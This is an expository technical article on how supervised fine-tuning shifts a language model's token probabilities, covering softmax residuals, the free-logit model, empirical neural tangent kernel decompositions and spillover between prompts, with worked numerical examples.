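# How supervised fine-tuning changes a language model's output probabilities

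## What a language model outputs and what fine-tuning trains

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) further trains a pretrained language model to raise the probability of given answers to given prompts. Training on questions paired with answers turns a model that continues text into one that mostly answers questions. The same method adapts a model to narrower jobs, such as summarising articles or writing database queries.

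Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates the change with the prompt "What is the capital of France?" A base model, which has only been pretrained, might continue with "What is the capital of Germany?" and more questions of the same kind. A fine-tuned model would respond "The capital of France is Paris." The base model could have produced that sentence too, but gave it a lower probability. Lambert reports that OpenAI's InstructGPT recipe used about 10,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning, and that Tülu 3, a later and fully open recipe, used about a million. Both recipes included other kinds of training afterwards.

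### From text to probabilities

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary usually contains tens of thousands to hundreds of thousands of tokens (Aboulalaâ, 2026, *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*). Given the tokens so far, the model outputs a probability for each token in the vocabulary to come next. This list of probabilities is called the next-token distribution.

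To compute it, the network first compresses the text so far into a single vector, typically a few thousand numbers long. Each token in the vocabulary has a vector of its own, and the inner product of the two vectors is that token's logit, a raw score that can be any real number. The softmax function then exponentiates the logits and divides each result by their sum:

p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σᵤ exp(z(u))

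Here z(v) is the logit of token v, and the sum is over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the vocabulary had only four tokens and the model had just read the question about France. The logits below are invented.

| Possible next token | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability | Probability if the logit of "Paris" were 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 3 | 20.09 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| The | 2 | 7.39 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
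| What | 1 | 2.72 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Lyon | 0 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

In the last column, only one logit has changed, but all four probabilities are different. The other three tokens lost probability because the sum in the denominator grew. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, because a constant added to every logit cancels.

A high probability means that a continuation is, in Aboulalaâ's words, "typical, not correct", because the training objective contains a term only for the text in the training data and none for the state of the world.

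### The probability of a whole answer

An answer is a sequence of tokens, and the model assigns each token a probability given the prompt and the tokens before it. Suppose the answer "Paris." is three tokens: the word, the full stop, and a special end token. If the model assigns them probabilities of 0.64, 0.5 and 0.9, the answer's probability is the product, 0.64 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.288.

Researchers usually work with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

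log P("Paris." | prompt) = log 0.64 + log 0.5 + log 0.9 = −0.446 − 0.693 − 0.105 = −1.245

Log-probabilities are never positive, and a value closer to zero means a likelier answer. They also fall as an answer gets longer. An answer of 100 tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a log-probability of about −69 even though no single token was unlikely. Log-probabilities are therefore much more informative for comparing the same answer before and after training, as most of the experiments on fine-tuning do, than for comparing a short answer with a long one.

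### The loss and teacher forcing

SFT minimises the negative of this quantity, summed over the tokens of each example answer and averaged over the examples. For "Paris." the loss is 1.245. This loss is a cross-entropy, which measures the mismatch between the predicted distribution and a target distribution. At each position, the target gives probability one to the token in the example and zero to every other token. The residual, the predicted distribution minus this target, sets the direction of the update.

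This target is stricter than the task requires. In *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026) point out that the token in an example is rarely the only valid continuation. "The" is a good way to start an answer about the capital of France, but if the example starts with "Paris", the target for "The" is zero, the same as for "Lyon". The loss does not distinguish good alternatives from wrong ones. Any difference in how training treats them must come from the model's existing probabilities or from the way its parameters link one output to another.

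Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss function as pretraining. Lambert explains that the data and the masking differ. Developers normally leave the prompt tokens out of the loss, so the model is trained to produce answers rather than predict users' questions. The prompt still affects training because every prediction in the answer depends on it.

In training, the model predicts each token from the correct preceding tokens, regardless of what it would have written itself, which is called teacher forcing. In the example, the model has to predict the full stop after "Paris" even if its own most likely opening was "The". A causal mask hides the later tokens from each position, so the network can compute the predictions for all positions in one pass. Researchers can also use teacher forcing to measure the log-probability of any answer to any prompt, including an answer the model would never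 write.

### What one training step does

The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry for each parameter of the model, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter rose. Gradient descent moves all the parameters a short way in the opposite direction:

θ′ = θ − η ∇L(θ)

θ stands for the parameters (GPT-3 has 175 billion of them), ∇L for the gradient and η for the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. SFT uses short steps. Lambert gives the figures for OLMo 2, an open model family, whose peak learning rate was 3 × 10⁻⁴ in pretraining and 1 × 10⁻⁵ in SFT, thirty times smaller. Short steps help the theory as well, because the standard formulas for the effect of a step ignore terms of order η².

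In practice, a step usually uses a batch, a small group of examples whose gradients the optimiser averages. An epoch is one pass through the whole training set. The SFT batches for OLMo 2 held 256 prompts. In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2025) used a training set of 5,000 examples and a batch size of 4, so an epoch took 1,250 steps. Under plain gradient descent, the effects of the examples in a batch add up, to first order, so the theory can start from a step on a single example.

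Two common techniques depart from plain gradient descent on all the parameters. The optimiser Adam (Kingma and Ba, 2014) keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient and uses them to give each parameter its own step size. LoRA (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) freezes the pretrained weights and trains only pairs of small matrices, whose products it adds to those weights. For GPT-3, this can cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of 10,000. Both techniques change the direction of a training step, so a formula derived for plain gradient descent on all the parameters may need adjusting before it applies to a run that uses either of them.

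### Three kinds of change

Suppose a developer takes one fine-tuning step on the France question with the answer "Paris." The step is meant to raise the probability that the model gives that answer to that prompt.

It also changes the probability of other answers to the same prompt, such as "The capital of France is Paris." or "Lyon." The probabilities of all possible answers to a prompt add up to one, so if the probability of "Paris." rises, the total probability of the other answers must fall by the same amount. One of those answers can still become more likely if the rest lose enough probability to offset its gain.

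Finally, the step can change answers to prompts that were not in the example, such as "What is the capital of Germany?" This happens because the model uses the same parameters for both prompts. The sum-to-one rule isn't the cause, since it applies to each prompt's distribution separately. We use "spillover" to mean a change in outputs on prompts outside the training data. Spillover may be welcome, as when a model fine-tuned on some questions gets better at answering others, or it may be an error, as when "Paris" becomes a more likely answer to the question about Germany.

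### Probability and generated text

A log-probability describes the model's distribution, but users see text. Generating text means repeatedly choosing a token and appending it. Greedy decoding always chooses the most likely token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. Training can change an answer's log-probability a lot with little visible effect on the text, or change it slightly with a large visible effect.

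Ren and Sutherland report that during SFT on small open models, the average log-probability of the trained answers rose from about −130 to about −90. For an answer with exactly those two values, the probability grew by a factor of e⁴⁰, or roughly 2 × 10¹⁷. It was still only about 8 × 10⁻⁴⁰ at the end, so nobody sampling from the model could expect to see the answer word for word. But if the answer were 50 tokens long, the typical probability per token would have risen from about 7% to about 17%, and the sampled text could well have moved towards the answer's wording and style, though the log-probability alone is not enough to tell how far.

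Suppose "The" has probability 0.50 as the first token and "Paris" has 0.48, and a training step swaps the two probabilities. The log-probability of "Paris" rises by only 0.04, but greedy decoding now always starts the answer with "Paris" instead of "The". Under sampling, a user would hardly notice the difference.

Greedy decoding can also miss large relative changes. Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of an unwanted answer from 0.1% to 2%. If another answer is the greedy output both before and after fine-tuning, a greedy test shows no change. With 100 samples per prompt, the chance of seeing the unwanted answer at least once rises from about 10% to about 87%.

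This matters in practice for unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular information from a model. Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, found that tests that used greedy decoding made unlearning look successful in models that still leaked the information when they sampled many answers. *Leak@k* (2025) illustrates one way this can happen. After sampling selected the first token of a sensitive answer, the model's probabilities for the rest of that answer rose sharply. Greedy decoding would have chosen a different first token and never reached that point.

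Log-probabilities show small changes and cover answers too rare to appear in a sample, so they are well suited to studying single training steps. To find out how often a behaviour occurs, though, an experimenter has to generate text and count the cases.

### The question

Ren and Sutherland frame the central question as how a gradient step on one input changes the model's prediction on another. The second input may be the same prompt with a different answer, or a different prompt.

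A language model can handle new prompts because, as Aboulalaâ describes, contexts with similar continuations get similar vectors, so what the model learns in one context transfers to others. For the same reason, a training step on one example can change predictions elsewhere, and a developer cannot simply prevent this without losing the generalisation too. A lookup table with a separate entry for every prompt would avoid these side effects, but it would have no output for a prompt it had never stored. How much a step on one input changes a prediction on another depends on how strongly the model's parameters link the two inputs, which the empirical neural tangent kernel (eNTK) measures, and on how the model distributed probability before the step.

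## How one training step moves probability between tokens

An SFT step that raises the probability of the target token (the one in the example answer) can also make some other tokens more likely. In a simplified model where every logit can move independently, a short formula uses the probabilities before the step to predict which tokens will become more likely and which less likely.

### The residual

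Call the target token t. The loss at its position is −log p(t), and putting in the softmax formula splits this into two terms:

L = −z(t) + log Σᵤ exp(z(u))

To find the gradient, raise one logit z(v) slightly and see how each term responds. The first term falls by the same amount if v is the target, and otherwise doesn't change. The second term rises at the rate exp(z(v)) / Σᵤ exp(z(u)), which is just p(v). So

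∂L/∂z(v) = p(v) − 1[v = t]

where 1[v = t] equals 1 for the target and 0 for every other token. This is the residual for a "one-hot" target, which has all its probability on one token.

In the earlier example about the capital of France, if "Paris" is the target, the residual is −0.36 for "Paris", 0.24 for "The", 0.09 for "What" and 0.03 for "Lyon". Gradient descent pushes each logit in the direction opposite to its residual, so the logit for "Paris" goes up and the others go down. The downward push on "The" is eight times as strong as the push on "Lyon" because "The" was eight times as likely.

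For a general target distribution Q, the gradient is p(v) − Q(v). Xie and colleagues also use this relationship in reverse to find the target that any differentiable token-level loss implicitly sets, which is p − g, where g is the loss's logit gradient. For example, halving a token's weight in the loss halves the gradient, so the implied target lies midway between the model's current distribution and the one-hot target.

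### The free-logit model

The free-logit model leaves out the parameters and lets gradient descent adjust each logit at one position directly. A step of size η then changes the logits by

Δz(v) = η (1[v = t] − p(v))

The log-probability of a token is its logit minus the logarithm of the softmax denominator. To first order, the logarithm of the denominator changes by the average of all the logit changes, weighted by probability:

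Σᵤ p(u) Δz(u) = η (p(t) − S), where S = Σᵤ p(u)²

Subtracting this from the token's own logit change gives

Δ log p(v) ≈ η (1[v = t] − p(v) − p(t) + S)

S is the probability that two independent draws from the distribution give the same token, and it measures how concentrated the distribution is. It equals 1 when one token has all the probability and 1/V when V tokens are equally likely. Multiplying the formula by p(v) gives the first-order change in the probability itself.

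### Which tokens rise and which fall

For the target token, the bracket equals 1 − 2p(t) + S, which is (1 − p(t))² plus the sum of the other tokens' squared probabilities. This is never negative and is zero only when p(t) = 1, so a small step raises the target's probability unless it is already 1.

For any other token v, the bracket is S − p(v) − p(t). The token's probability falls if p(v) + p(t) exceeds S and rises if it is less than S.

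A non-target token's probability can rise even though the step lowers the logit of every token except the target. This happens when the logit of another non-target token with high probability falls enough to shrink the softmax denominator, which raises the probability of a token whose own logit hardly moved.

If the most likely token isn't the target, its probability always falls. S is an average of the probabilities, each weighted by itself, so it can't exceed the largest one. The largest probability plus p(t) is therefore greater than S. If the target is itself the most likely token, p(t) is at least S for the same reason, and every other token's probability falls.

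The probabilities of all the other tokens can start to fall before the target becomes the most likely token. Let C be the probability that two independent draws from the other tokens match, after rescaling their probabilities to add up to one. All the other tokens fall once the target's probability, p(t), reaches C/(1 + C). If one other token has nearly all the remaining probability, C is close to 1 and p(t) must reach about 50%. If the remaining probability is spread widely enough that C is 0.1, p(t) only has to reach about 9%. So unlikely non-target tokens mainly gain probability when the model was confident in one token and the example contained a different, unlikely one.

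### A four-token example

Suppose four tokens A, B, C and D have probabilities 0.70, 0.20, 0.06 and 0.04, and the step size is 0.1. The sum of the squared probabilities is S = 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.0036 + 0.0016 = 0.5352. The exact results in the table come from adding the changes to the logits and applying the softmax again.

| Token | Before | Logit change, target C | After, target C | Logit change, target A | After, target A |
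|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | −0.070 | 0.684 | +0.030 | 0.709 |
| B | 0.20 | −0.020 | 0.205 | −0.020 | 0.193 |
| C | 0.06 | +0.094 | 0.069 | −0.006 | 0.059 |
| D | 0.04 | −0.004 | 0.042 | −0.004 | 0.039 |

When C is the target, a non-target token loses probability only if it starts above S − p(C) = 0.4752, and only A does. A loses about 0.016, of which 56% goes to C, 33% to B and 11% to D. Nearly half of the probability that A loses goes to tokens that were not in the example. Although B gains more than D, D's probability rises by a larger percentage of its starting value (4.4% against 2.7%).

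When A is the target, the line is at 0.5352 − 0.70 = −0.1648. No token's probability can be below a negative number, so B, C and D all lose probability.

The formula is symmetric between the target and any other token, so to first order, training on C lowers the log-probability of A by about 0.022, and training on A lowers that of C by the same amount.

With a long step the first-order rule can fail. The exact new probability is

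p′(v) = p(v) exp(Δz(v)) / Σᵤ p(u) exp(Δz(u))

With C as the target and a step size of 2.5 instead of 0.1, the probabilities become about 0.134, 0.134, 0.693 and 0.040. B now falls sharply, and D ends slightly below its starting value, because the target takes so much probability that no other token gains any.

A large step probably explains the result of a toy experiment by Ren and Sutherland. They took a classifier with 50 classes and a random input vector of five features, and trained only its output layer for one step with a learning rate of 0.5. The target class's probability rose and all the others fell, and they report that this was consistent across different settings. In such a classifier, the logits for the trained input move exactly as in the free-logit model, with an effective step size equal to the learning rate η times the squared length of the feature vector. The rise-or-fall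 rule should therefore hold for small steps, and the other classes won't necessarily all fall. But if the random features had mean zero and variance one, the squared length would average 5 and the effective step size 2.5, which is large enough to lower even classes that a small step would raise.

### Why unlikely targets produce large updates

The target's entry in the residual is p(t) − 1, which in the example is −0.94 when C is the target and −0.30 when A is. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) points out that the correction gets stronger as the target's probability gets lower, so tokens the model already predicts confidently receive relatively small updates.

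Li (2025), in *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, derived the size of the whole logit update. The paper is about reinforcement learning, where a score called the advantage multiplies each update, but setting the advantage to 1 gives the SFT case. The length of the update vector is then

η √(1 − 2p(t) + S)

The length of the logit change, η times the length of the residual, is 0.119 when C is the target and 0.037 when A is. The target's log-probability rises by η times the squared length of the residual, so the gain is about ten times larger for C (0.142) than for A (0.014).

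The length of the logit update approaches its maximum, √2 times the learning rate η, when the target token has almost no probability and another token has almost all of it. The length falls to zero as the target's probability approaches 1.

Some accounts instead link the size of the update to entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. *Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking* (2026) calculates that the squared length of the residual is about 1 − 1/V at a high-entropy position. It compares this with a position where the model is confident in the example token and concludes that high-entropy tokens dominate the SFT gradient. The comparison leaves out positions where the model is confident in a different token, which also have low entropy but where the squared length can approach 2.

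*How to Allocate, How to Learn?* (2026) also finds a gradient norm near 1 at high entropy and near 0 at low entropy, but for tokens that the model samples itself. Averaged over those samples, the squared norm is 1 − S, where S is the sum of the squared token probabilities. This approaches 0 when the model is confident, because a confident model rarely samples a token to which it gives low probability. In SFT the tokens come from a dataset, so low entropy doesn't guarantee a small update.

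A large update to the logits can still mean a small change in probability. The target's probability changes by

Δp(t) ≈ η p(t) [(1 − p(t))² + Σ p(u)²], with the sum over the other tokens

When the target's probability is 0.0001, the factor p(t) keeps the change in probability tiny, even though the log-probability rises quickly. If the model splits its probability evenly between the target and one other token, the gain is η/4. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (RRV, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the target's probability is 1 − ε, for small ε, the gain is proportional to ε². At 99%, the residual is therefore about ten times shorter than at 90%, and the gain is about a hundred times smaller. Training on one example therefore slows down by itself as the model learns the target.

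A target may be unlikely because the example contains a fact the model lacks, an unusual wording of something it already predicts well, or a typing error, and the size of the residual doesn't distinguish these cases. Several methods therefore reduce the influence of unlikely targets. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* describes DFT, which weights each token according to the model's probability for it, and ProFit, which masks low-probability tokens. The paper also notes that a non-negative weight can change the size of a token's gradient but can't reverse its sign. In the free-logit model, such a weight rescales η, so for small steps it doesn't change which tokens at that position gain probability and which lose it.

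### The same rule in on-policy distillation

In on-policy distillation, a student model writes its own answers and a teacher model scores each token. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers*, analyse a common version in which the score, A, is the teacher's log-probability for the sampled token minus the student's. If the student samples token u, their proposition for a single position is

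Δ log p(v) = η A B(v, u) + O(η²)

B(v, u) = Σ_b (1[v = b] − p(b)) (1[u = b] − p(b))

Multiplying out the brackets gives 1 − 2p(u) + S when v is the sampled token and S − p(v) − p(u) when it isn't. Setting A = 1 and replacing the sampled token with the example token gives the SFT formula. Zhang and colleagues call the dividing line, S − p(u), the watershed, and also prove the two results about the most likely token. RRV and colleagues derived the same expression for non-target tokens in their work on reinforcement learning.

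Zhang and colleagues checked the proposition on randomly generated distributions over 100 tokens and found that the predicted changes closely matched the actual ones. The simulation satisfies the free-logit assumption by construction, so it confirms the algebra but doesn't test whether the assumption holds in a language model.

SFT and this kind of distillation differ in the value of A and in how the token is chosen. In distillation, A is negative whenever the teacher gives the sampled token a lower probability than the student does, and this reverses the signs in the rule. A token also gets a direct update only when the student samples it, so a token with a probability of 0.001 gets one about once in a thousand visits to that position. SFT trains on whatever token the example contains, however unlikely. Zhang and colleagues say that SFT helps before distillation partly because it raises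 the probability of the tokens that the teacher prefers, so the student samples them more often.

### What the free-logit model leaves out

The free-logit model assumes that the eNTK is the identity matrix at the trained position and zero between that position and any other. Neither assumption holds in a real language model.

All the logits at a position depend on the same context vector, so changing that vector affects them all. If "Paris" and "Lyon" have similar token vectors, a step that raises the logit of "Paris" can also raise the logit of "Lyon", whereas in the free-logit model the logit of a non-target token can only fall.

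The free-logit model also leaves out most of the effect on other answers. Under teacher forcing, the only contexts in the training example are the prompt alone and the prompt followed by the beginnings of the example answer. If that answer is "Paris.", the step can change the probability of "The capital of France is Paris." only through its first word, because every later word follows a context that isn't in the example. The probabilities of answers to other prompts don't change at all.

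Zhang and colleagues measured how much the links between positions matter in distillation runs on small open models. According to their proposition, a small step should move the log-probability of each sampled token in the direction of its score A. This happened almost every time when an update included only one position, but agreement fell as they added positions, and in ordinary training it was about 50%, no better than chance. The prediction failed because it assumes that positions are independent, not because the steps were too long. A first-order formula that included the effects between positions closely matched the measured changes after one step of plain gradient descent.

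The 50% figure probably doesn't carry over to SFT. Distillation updates can easily cancel because they raise the token's probability at some positions and lower it at others, whereas in SFT the update from every position raises the probability of its own target. Ren and Sutherland observed that the log-probability of trained answers rarely drops during SFT.

The predictions about size were more accurate in the distillation runs. Low-probability tokens often had large changes in log-probability but small changes in probability, and tokens of intermediate probability had the largest changes in probability, as the free-logit formula predicts.

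## How a step on one example changes predictions on another

In a real model, unlike in the free-logit model, a step on the question about France also changes the logits for the question about Germany. Ren and Sutherland derived a first-order formula for such changes. It multiplies the residual at the trained input by the eNTK, which links the two inputs, and by a matrix that depends on the model's current prediction at the other input.

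### The decomposition

The derivation is simplest when each input has one token to predict. Here u is the trained input and o is the observed input. J(u) is the Jacobian of the logits at u, a matrix with a row for every token in the vocabulary and a column for every parameter. Each entry is the rate at which the token's logit changes as the parameter increases.

The loss depends on the parameters only through the logits at u. By the chain rule, its gradient is J(u)ᵀG(u), where G(u) is the residual. One step of gradient descent therefore changes the parameters by

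Δθ = −η J(u)ᵀ G(u)

To first order, the logits at o change by their own Jacobian times this amount:

Δz(o) ≈ J(o) Δθ = −η J(o) J(u)ᵀ G(u)

The last link runs from logits to log-probabilities. As in the free-logit model, each log-probability changes by the token's own logit change minus the average of all the logit changes, weighted by the probabilities at o. The matrix A(o) = I − 1p(o)ᵀ, in which 1 is a column of ones, carries out this subtraction. The result is

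Δ log p(o) ≈ −η A(o) K(o, u) G(u), with K(o, u) = J(o) J(u)ᵀ

K is the eNTK. For a vocabulary of V tokens, G is a list of V numbers, and A and K are V × V matrices. The formula ignores terms of order η², which also grow with the squared size of the logit gradients at u. These terms are small if the learning rate is small and the gradients stay bounded. Many developers already cap the length of the gradient to keep training stable.

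G(u) pushes the logits at u towards the target, and K(o, u) converts that push into changes in the logits at o. If K(o, u) is zero, the logits at o don't change, however large the residual G(u) is.

Ren's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, describes A as a centring operator and writes out the full matrix. The appendix to the conference paper prints the transpose of this matrix. If the model is almost certain of one token at o, the weighted average that A subtracts nearly equals that token's own logit change, so the token's log-probability hardly changes even when K is large.

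### From single tokens to whole answers

A language model makes a prediction at every position of an answer. The change at position m of the observed answer is a sum over all the positions l of the trained answer:

Δ log p(o, m) ≈ −η Σₗ A(o, m) K(o, m; u, l) G(u, l)

Because of the causal mask and teacher forcing, the logits at position l depend only on the prompt and the given answer tokens before l. Each position can therefore be treated as a separate input, and the single-token derivation applies to every pair of positions. The formula doesn't directly describe generated text, where each token the model chooses changes the context for the next.

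The change in the log-probability of a whole observed answer is the sum of the entries for the answer's actual token at each position. A trained answer of 20 tokens and an observed answer of 30 tokens involve 600 kernel matrices, one for each pair of token positions.

K depends on the answers as well as the prompts, so the formula also covers two answers to the same prompt. Training on the answer "Paris." can change the model's prediction for the first word of the answer "The capital of France is Paris." It also changes the prediction after "The capital of France is" if K links that position to the one where the training example contained "Paris". Ren and Sutherland tested this kind of effect by tracking the probabilities of paraphrases and other answers during fine-tuning.

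### What the kernel contains

The entry of K in row i and column j is

Kᵢⱼ(o, u) = Σ_μ (∂zᵢ(o)/∂θ_μ) (∂zⱼ(u)/∂θ_μ)

where the sum runs over all the parameters. It gives the rise in token i's logit at o, per unit of learning rate, when the residual pushes token j's logit at u upwards by one unit. A single parameter contributes only if it affects both logits.

The full matrix is usually too large to compute. Gemma-3-270M, a small open language model, has a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens, so K has about 69 billion entries for one pair of positions. Mohamadi, Bae and Sutherland (2022) estimate in *A Fast, Well-Founded Approximation to the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel* that the kernel for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images with only ten classes, takes up more than 1.8 terabytes.

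Predicting the effect of one step doesn't require computing the full matrix. J(u)ᵀG(u) is the ordinary training gradient. Multiplying it by J(o) gives the rate at which the logits at o change as the parameters move along that gradient, which takes one more derivative to compute. Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, used products of this kind to study the kernel of Gemma-3-270M without storing it. Ren and Sutherland didn't compute K for their language models, but estimated a lower bound on its size from the measured changes in log-probability.

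The structure of the model's last layer shows what K does. The logits are z = W h, where h is the context vector and each row of the output matrix W is one token's vector. An entry in row i of W affects only token i's logit, at a rate equal to the matching entry of h. Training W therefore contributes the inner product of the two context vectors times the identity matrix. All the layers below affect the logits only through h, so their contribution has W on one side and its transpose on the other:

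K(o, u) = (h(o) · h(u)) I + W H(o, u) Wᵀ

H(o, u) is the corresponding kernel for the context vectors. Its entries are the inner products of the gradients of the context vectors' entries with respect to the lower-layer parameters. Lin derives both parts of this expression. The sum applies to models that use W only at the output. Some models also use W to turn input tokens into vectors, which adds further terms.

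The training method also changes the kernel. If LoRA leaves W frozen, the part with the identity matrix disappears, and every change in the logits must come through the context vector. Adam rescales each parameter's update. If those scales were fixed, each product in the sum for Kᵢⱼ would be weighted by its parameter's scale. In practice, the scales depend on the current and earlier gradients.

### The effect of training the output matrix

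Suppose for now that only W changes. The logit changes at o are then the changes that the free-logit model gives at u, multiplied by the inner product of the two context vectors. A positive inner product raises the target token's logit at both inputs, a negative one lowers it at o, and zero leaves the logits at o unchanged.

Take the earlier four-token example in which C was the target. The residual is (0.70, 0.20, −0.94, 0.04) for tokens A, B, C and D. Let the learning rate be 0.1, and suppose that a second prompt currently gives all four tokens a probability of 0.25. If the inner product is 0.8, the logit changes at the second prompt are

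−0.1 × 0.8 × (0.70, 0.20, −0.94, 0.04) = (−0.056, −0.016, +0.075, −0.003)

The average of these changes is zero because the entries of a residual add up to zero and the four tokens are equally likely. The log-probability of C therefore rises by about 0.075. With an inner product of 0.1, it rises by 0.009.

The table adds three other cases. The changes in log-probability are first-order, and the final probabilities are exact for the given logit changes.

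| Prediction at the second prompt | Inner product | Change in log-probability of C | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four tokens at 0.25 | 0.8 | +0.075 | 0.250 → 0.269 |
| All four tokens at 0.25 | 0.1 | +0.009 | 0.250 → 0.252 |
| All four tokens at 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.047 | 0.250 → 0.238 |
| A at 0.97, the others at 0.01 | 0.8 | +0.129 | 0.010 → 0.011 |
| C at 0.97, the others at 0.01 | 0.8 | +0.003 | 0.970 → 0.973 |

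The three rows with an inner product of 0.8 have the same logit changes, so the differences between them come entirely from A(o). When the model is confident in token A, the log-probability of C rises most, but C's probability barely changes.

The same push can have opposite effects on a token's probability at different prompts. Token B's probability rose at the trained prompt but fell from 0.250 to 0.246 at the second prompt, where A is no more likely than the other tokens.

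### The effect of training the layers below

When only W changes, the push goes to the same token at both inputs. A step on "Paris" can make "Paris" more likely as an answer about Germany, but it has no special effect on "Lyon" or "Berlin". Training the lower layers can also move other tokens, depending on their output vectors. Write w(i) for the output vector of token i and w̄ for the average output vector at u, weighted by the model's probabilities there. Multiplying out W H Wᵀ G gives the contribution of the lower layers to token i's logit:

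Δz(i) at o ≈ η w(i) · H(o, u) (w(t) − w̄)

The step moves the context vector at o in the direction H(o, u)(w(t) − w̄), and a token's logit rises if its output vector has a positive dot product with that direction. The change therefore depends on how the token compares with both the target and the tokens that the model already expected, so similarity to the target alone does not guarantee a rise.

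In an invented example with two-dimensional output vectors, H is the identity matrix and the target is "Paris". The example compares two cases, and "Paris" starts with a probability of 0.1 in each. The model gives 0.8 to "The" and 0.1 to "Lyon" in the first case, and 0.1 to "The" and 0.8 to "Lyon" in the second.

| Token | Output vector | Logit change if "The" had 0.8 | Logit change if "Lyon" had 0.8 |
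|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | (1, 0) | +0.82η | +0.26η |
| Lyon | (0.8, 0.6) | +0.14η | −0.14η |
| The | (0, 1) | −0.86η | −0.58η |

"Lyon" has the same output vector in both cases. Its logit rises when "The" was the model's most likely token, because the step moves the context vector towards city names. When "Lyon" was the most likely token, its logit falls because the step moves the context vector towards the target city and away from "Lyon".

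In a real model, H isn't the identity matrix, and it can also rotate directions. Learning that the capital of France is Paris might therefore raise the probability of "Berlin" for the question about Germany, if the model uses the same parameters to look up the capital in both cases. The formula allows this, but finding out whether it happens requires measuring H or testing the model after the step.

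Some researchers simplify K to a single number for each pair of inputs times the identity matrix, which rules out all effects between different tokens. This simplification is accurate for extremely wide networks with random weights. Mohamadi and colleagues tested it on four types of image classifier by comparing the diagonal and off-diagonal entries of K for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, before training and at intervals over 200 epochs. Before training, the off-diagonal part shrank as the networks became wider, consistent with a proof that its relative size falls with the square root of the width. But for most practical networks, they found that K was very far from diagonal.

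Language models probably depart from the diagonal form too. Random output vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, which keeps the links between tokens weak. But pretraining can give related tokens similar vectors, which strengthens the links between them. The image experiments can't show how strong these links are in a model with a vocabulary of hundreds of thousands of tokens.

### What "similar" means here

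Ren and Sutherland treat K as the model's measure of similarity between inputs, and use its Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) to measure how strongly one input influences another. The formula for K has no term for meaning, though two prompts with related meanings may well have a large K, because pretraining gives similar vectors to contexts with similar continuations. The inner product of two context vectors depends on their lengths as well as their directions, and H depends on which parameters the two computations share.

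Lin's experiments give some idea of which inputs are similar under the kernel. One used a single-layer transformer trained to add two numbers modulo 29. Lin computed the kernel's leading eigenvectors, the patterns across inputs that a training step changes most readily. For the output matrix, these patterns overlapped almost completely with features that depend only on the sum. In this part of the kernel, 3 + 5 and 1 + 7 are similar inputs although they share no numbers. For the attention and lower feed-forward weights, the leading patterns instead followed the individual numbers. The overlap with the sum appeared during training, so the model had learned this kind of similarity. The overlap grew fastest at about the time the model began to solve problems outside its training set.

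For Gemma-3-270M, Lin used 1,024 passages from TinyStories, a dataset of simple stories, to compute the kernel's 25 leading patterns for one weight matrix in each of the model's 18 layers. Some of these patterns closely tracked the grammar of the next word. The best one for nouns had an AUROC of 0.994, which is the probability that a random passage with a noun next scores higher than a random passage without one. Guessing would give 0.5, and a standard analysis of the model's activations reached 0.964. The kernel did better than that analysis on 13 of the 14 grammatical features, though often by a small margin.

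These results make it plausible that a training step spreads partly along grammatical lines, but they come from a small model and very simple text. Lin also notes that they are correlations, because the experiment didn't train the model on one passage and measure the change on another. The experiment also left out the output matrix, so it doesn't show how much each part contributes to the full kernel.

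Semantic similarity is a reasonable guide to which pairs of inputs have a large K, but it can't replace measuring K. Ren and Sutherland found that, for their language models, all answers written by ChatGPT were close to one another, whatever the answers meant. The norm of K also has no sign, so a large K can lower a token's probability as easily as raise it.

### An illustration with handwritten digits

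Ren and Sutherland illustrate the decomposition with MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. MNIST has only ten labels, so K is a 10 × 10 matrix for each pair of images and is easy to compute. They trained LeNet, a small image classifier, for one step on a picture of a 4, using a large learning rate to make the effects visible.

After a training step on an image of a 4, the probability of the label "4" rose on another image of a 4. It also rose on an image of a 9, where "4" is the wrong label, while the predictions for a 0 hardly changed. The residual was the same in all three cases. A 4 and a 9 have similar shapes, so the network's gradients for the two images are similar and part of the increase in "4" carries over to the 9.

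As these effects accumulated over many steps, the network gave images of 4s an unusually high probability of being 9s, and vice versa. Other pairs that look alike, such as 3 and 5 or 5 and 8, showed the same pattern. Ren adds that the pattern faded as the network approached convergence, as expected when the residuals shrink.

Ren and Sutherland also measured the kernel directly. They chose 20 images of each digit, computed the norm of K for every pair among the 200 images, and averaged the results by digit. The 4–9 and 5–8 pairs again stood out. The ranking of the digits stayed fairly stable after the early epochs, which matters for applying the one-step formula to a longer run.

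The pattern after many steps is weak evidence for the formula on its own, because any imperfect classifier will confuse digits that look alike. The single step tests the formula more directly, since only one known example changes the parameters. But the MNIST experiment only illustrates the formula and doesn't test it on a language model. Each image has one label, the network is tiny, and a person can see which digits are similar.

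### Tracing a prediction back to training examples

The same formula can answer the reverse question: which training examples made a particular answer more likely? For one answer token y, only one row of A(o) matters. That row is the one-hot vector for y minus p(o), which is the negative of the residual that o would have if y were its target. The decomposition then reduces to

Δ log p(y | o) ≈ η G(o)ᵀ K(o, u) G(u) = η ∇L(o) · ∇L(u)

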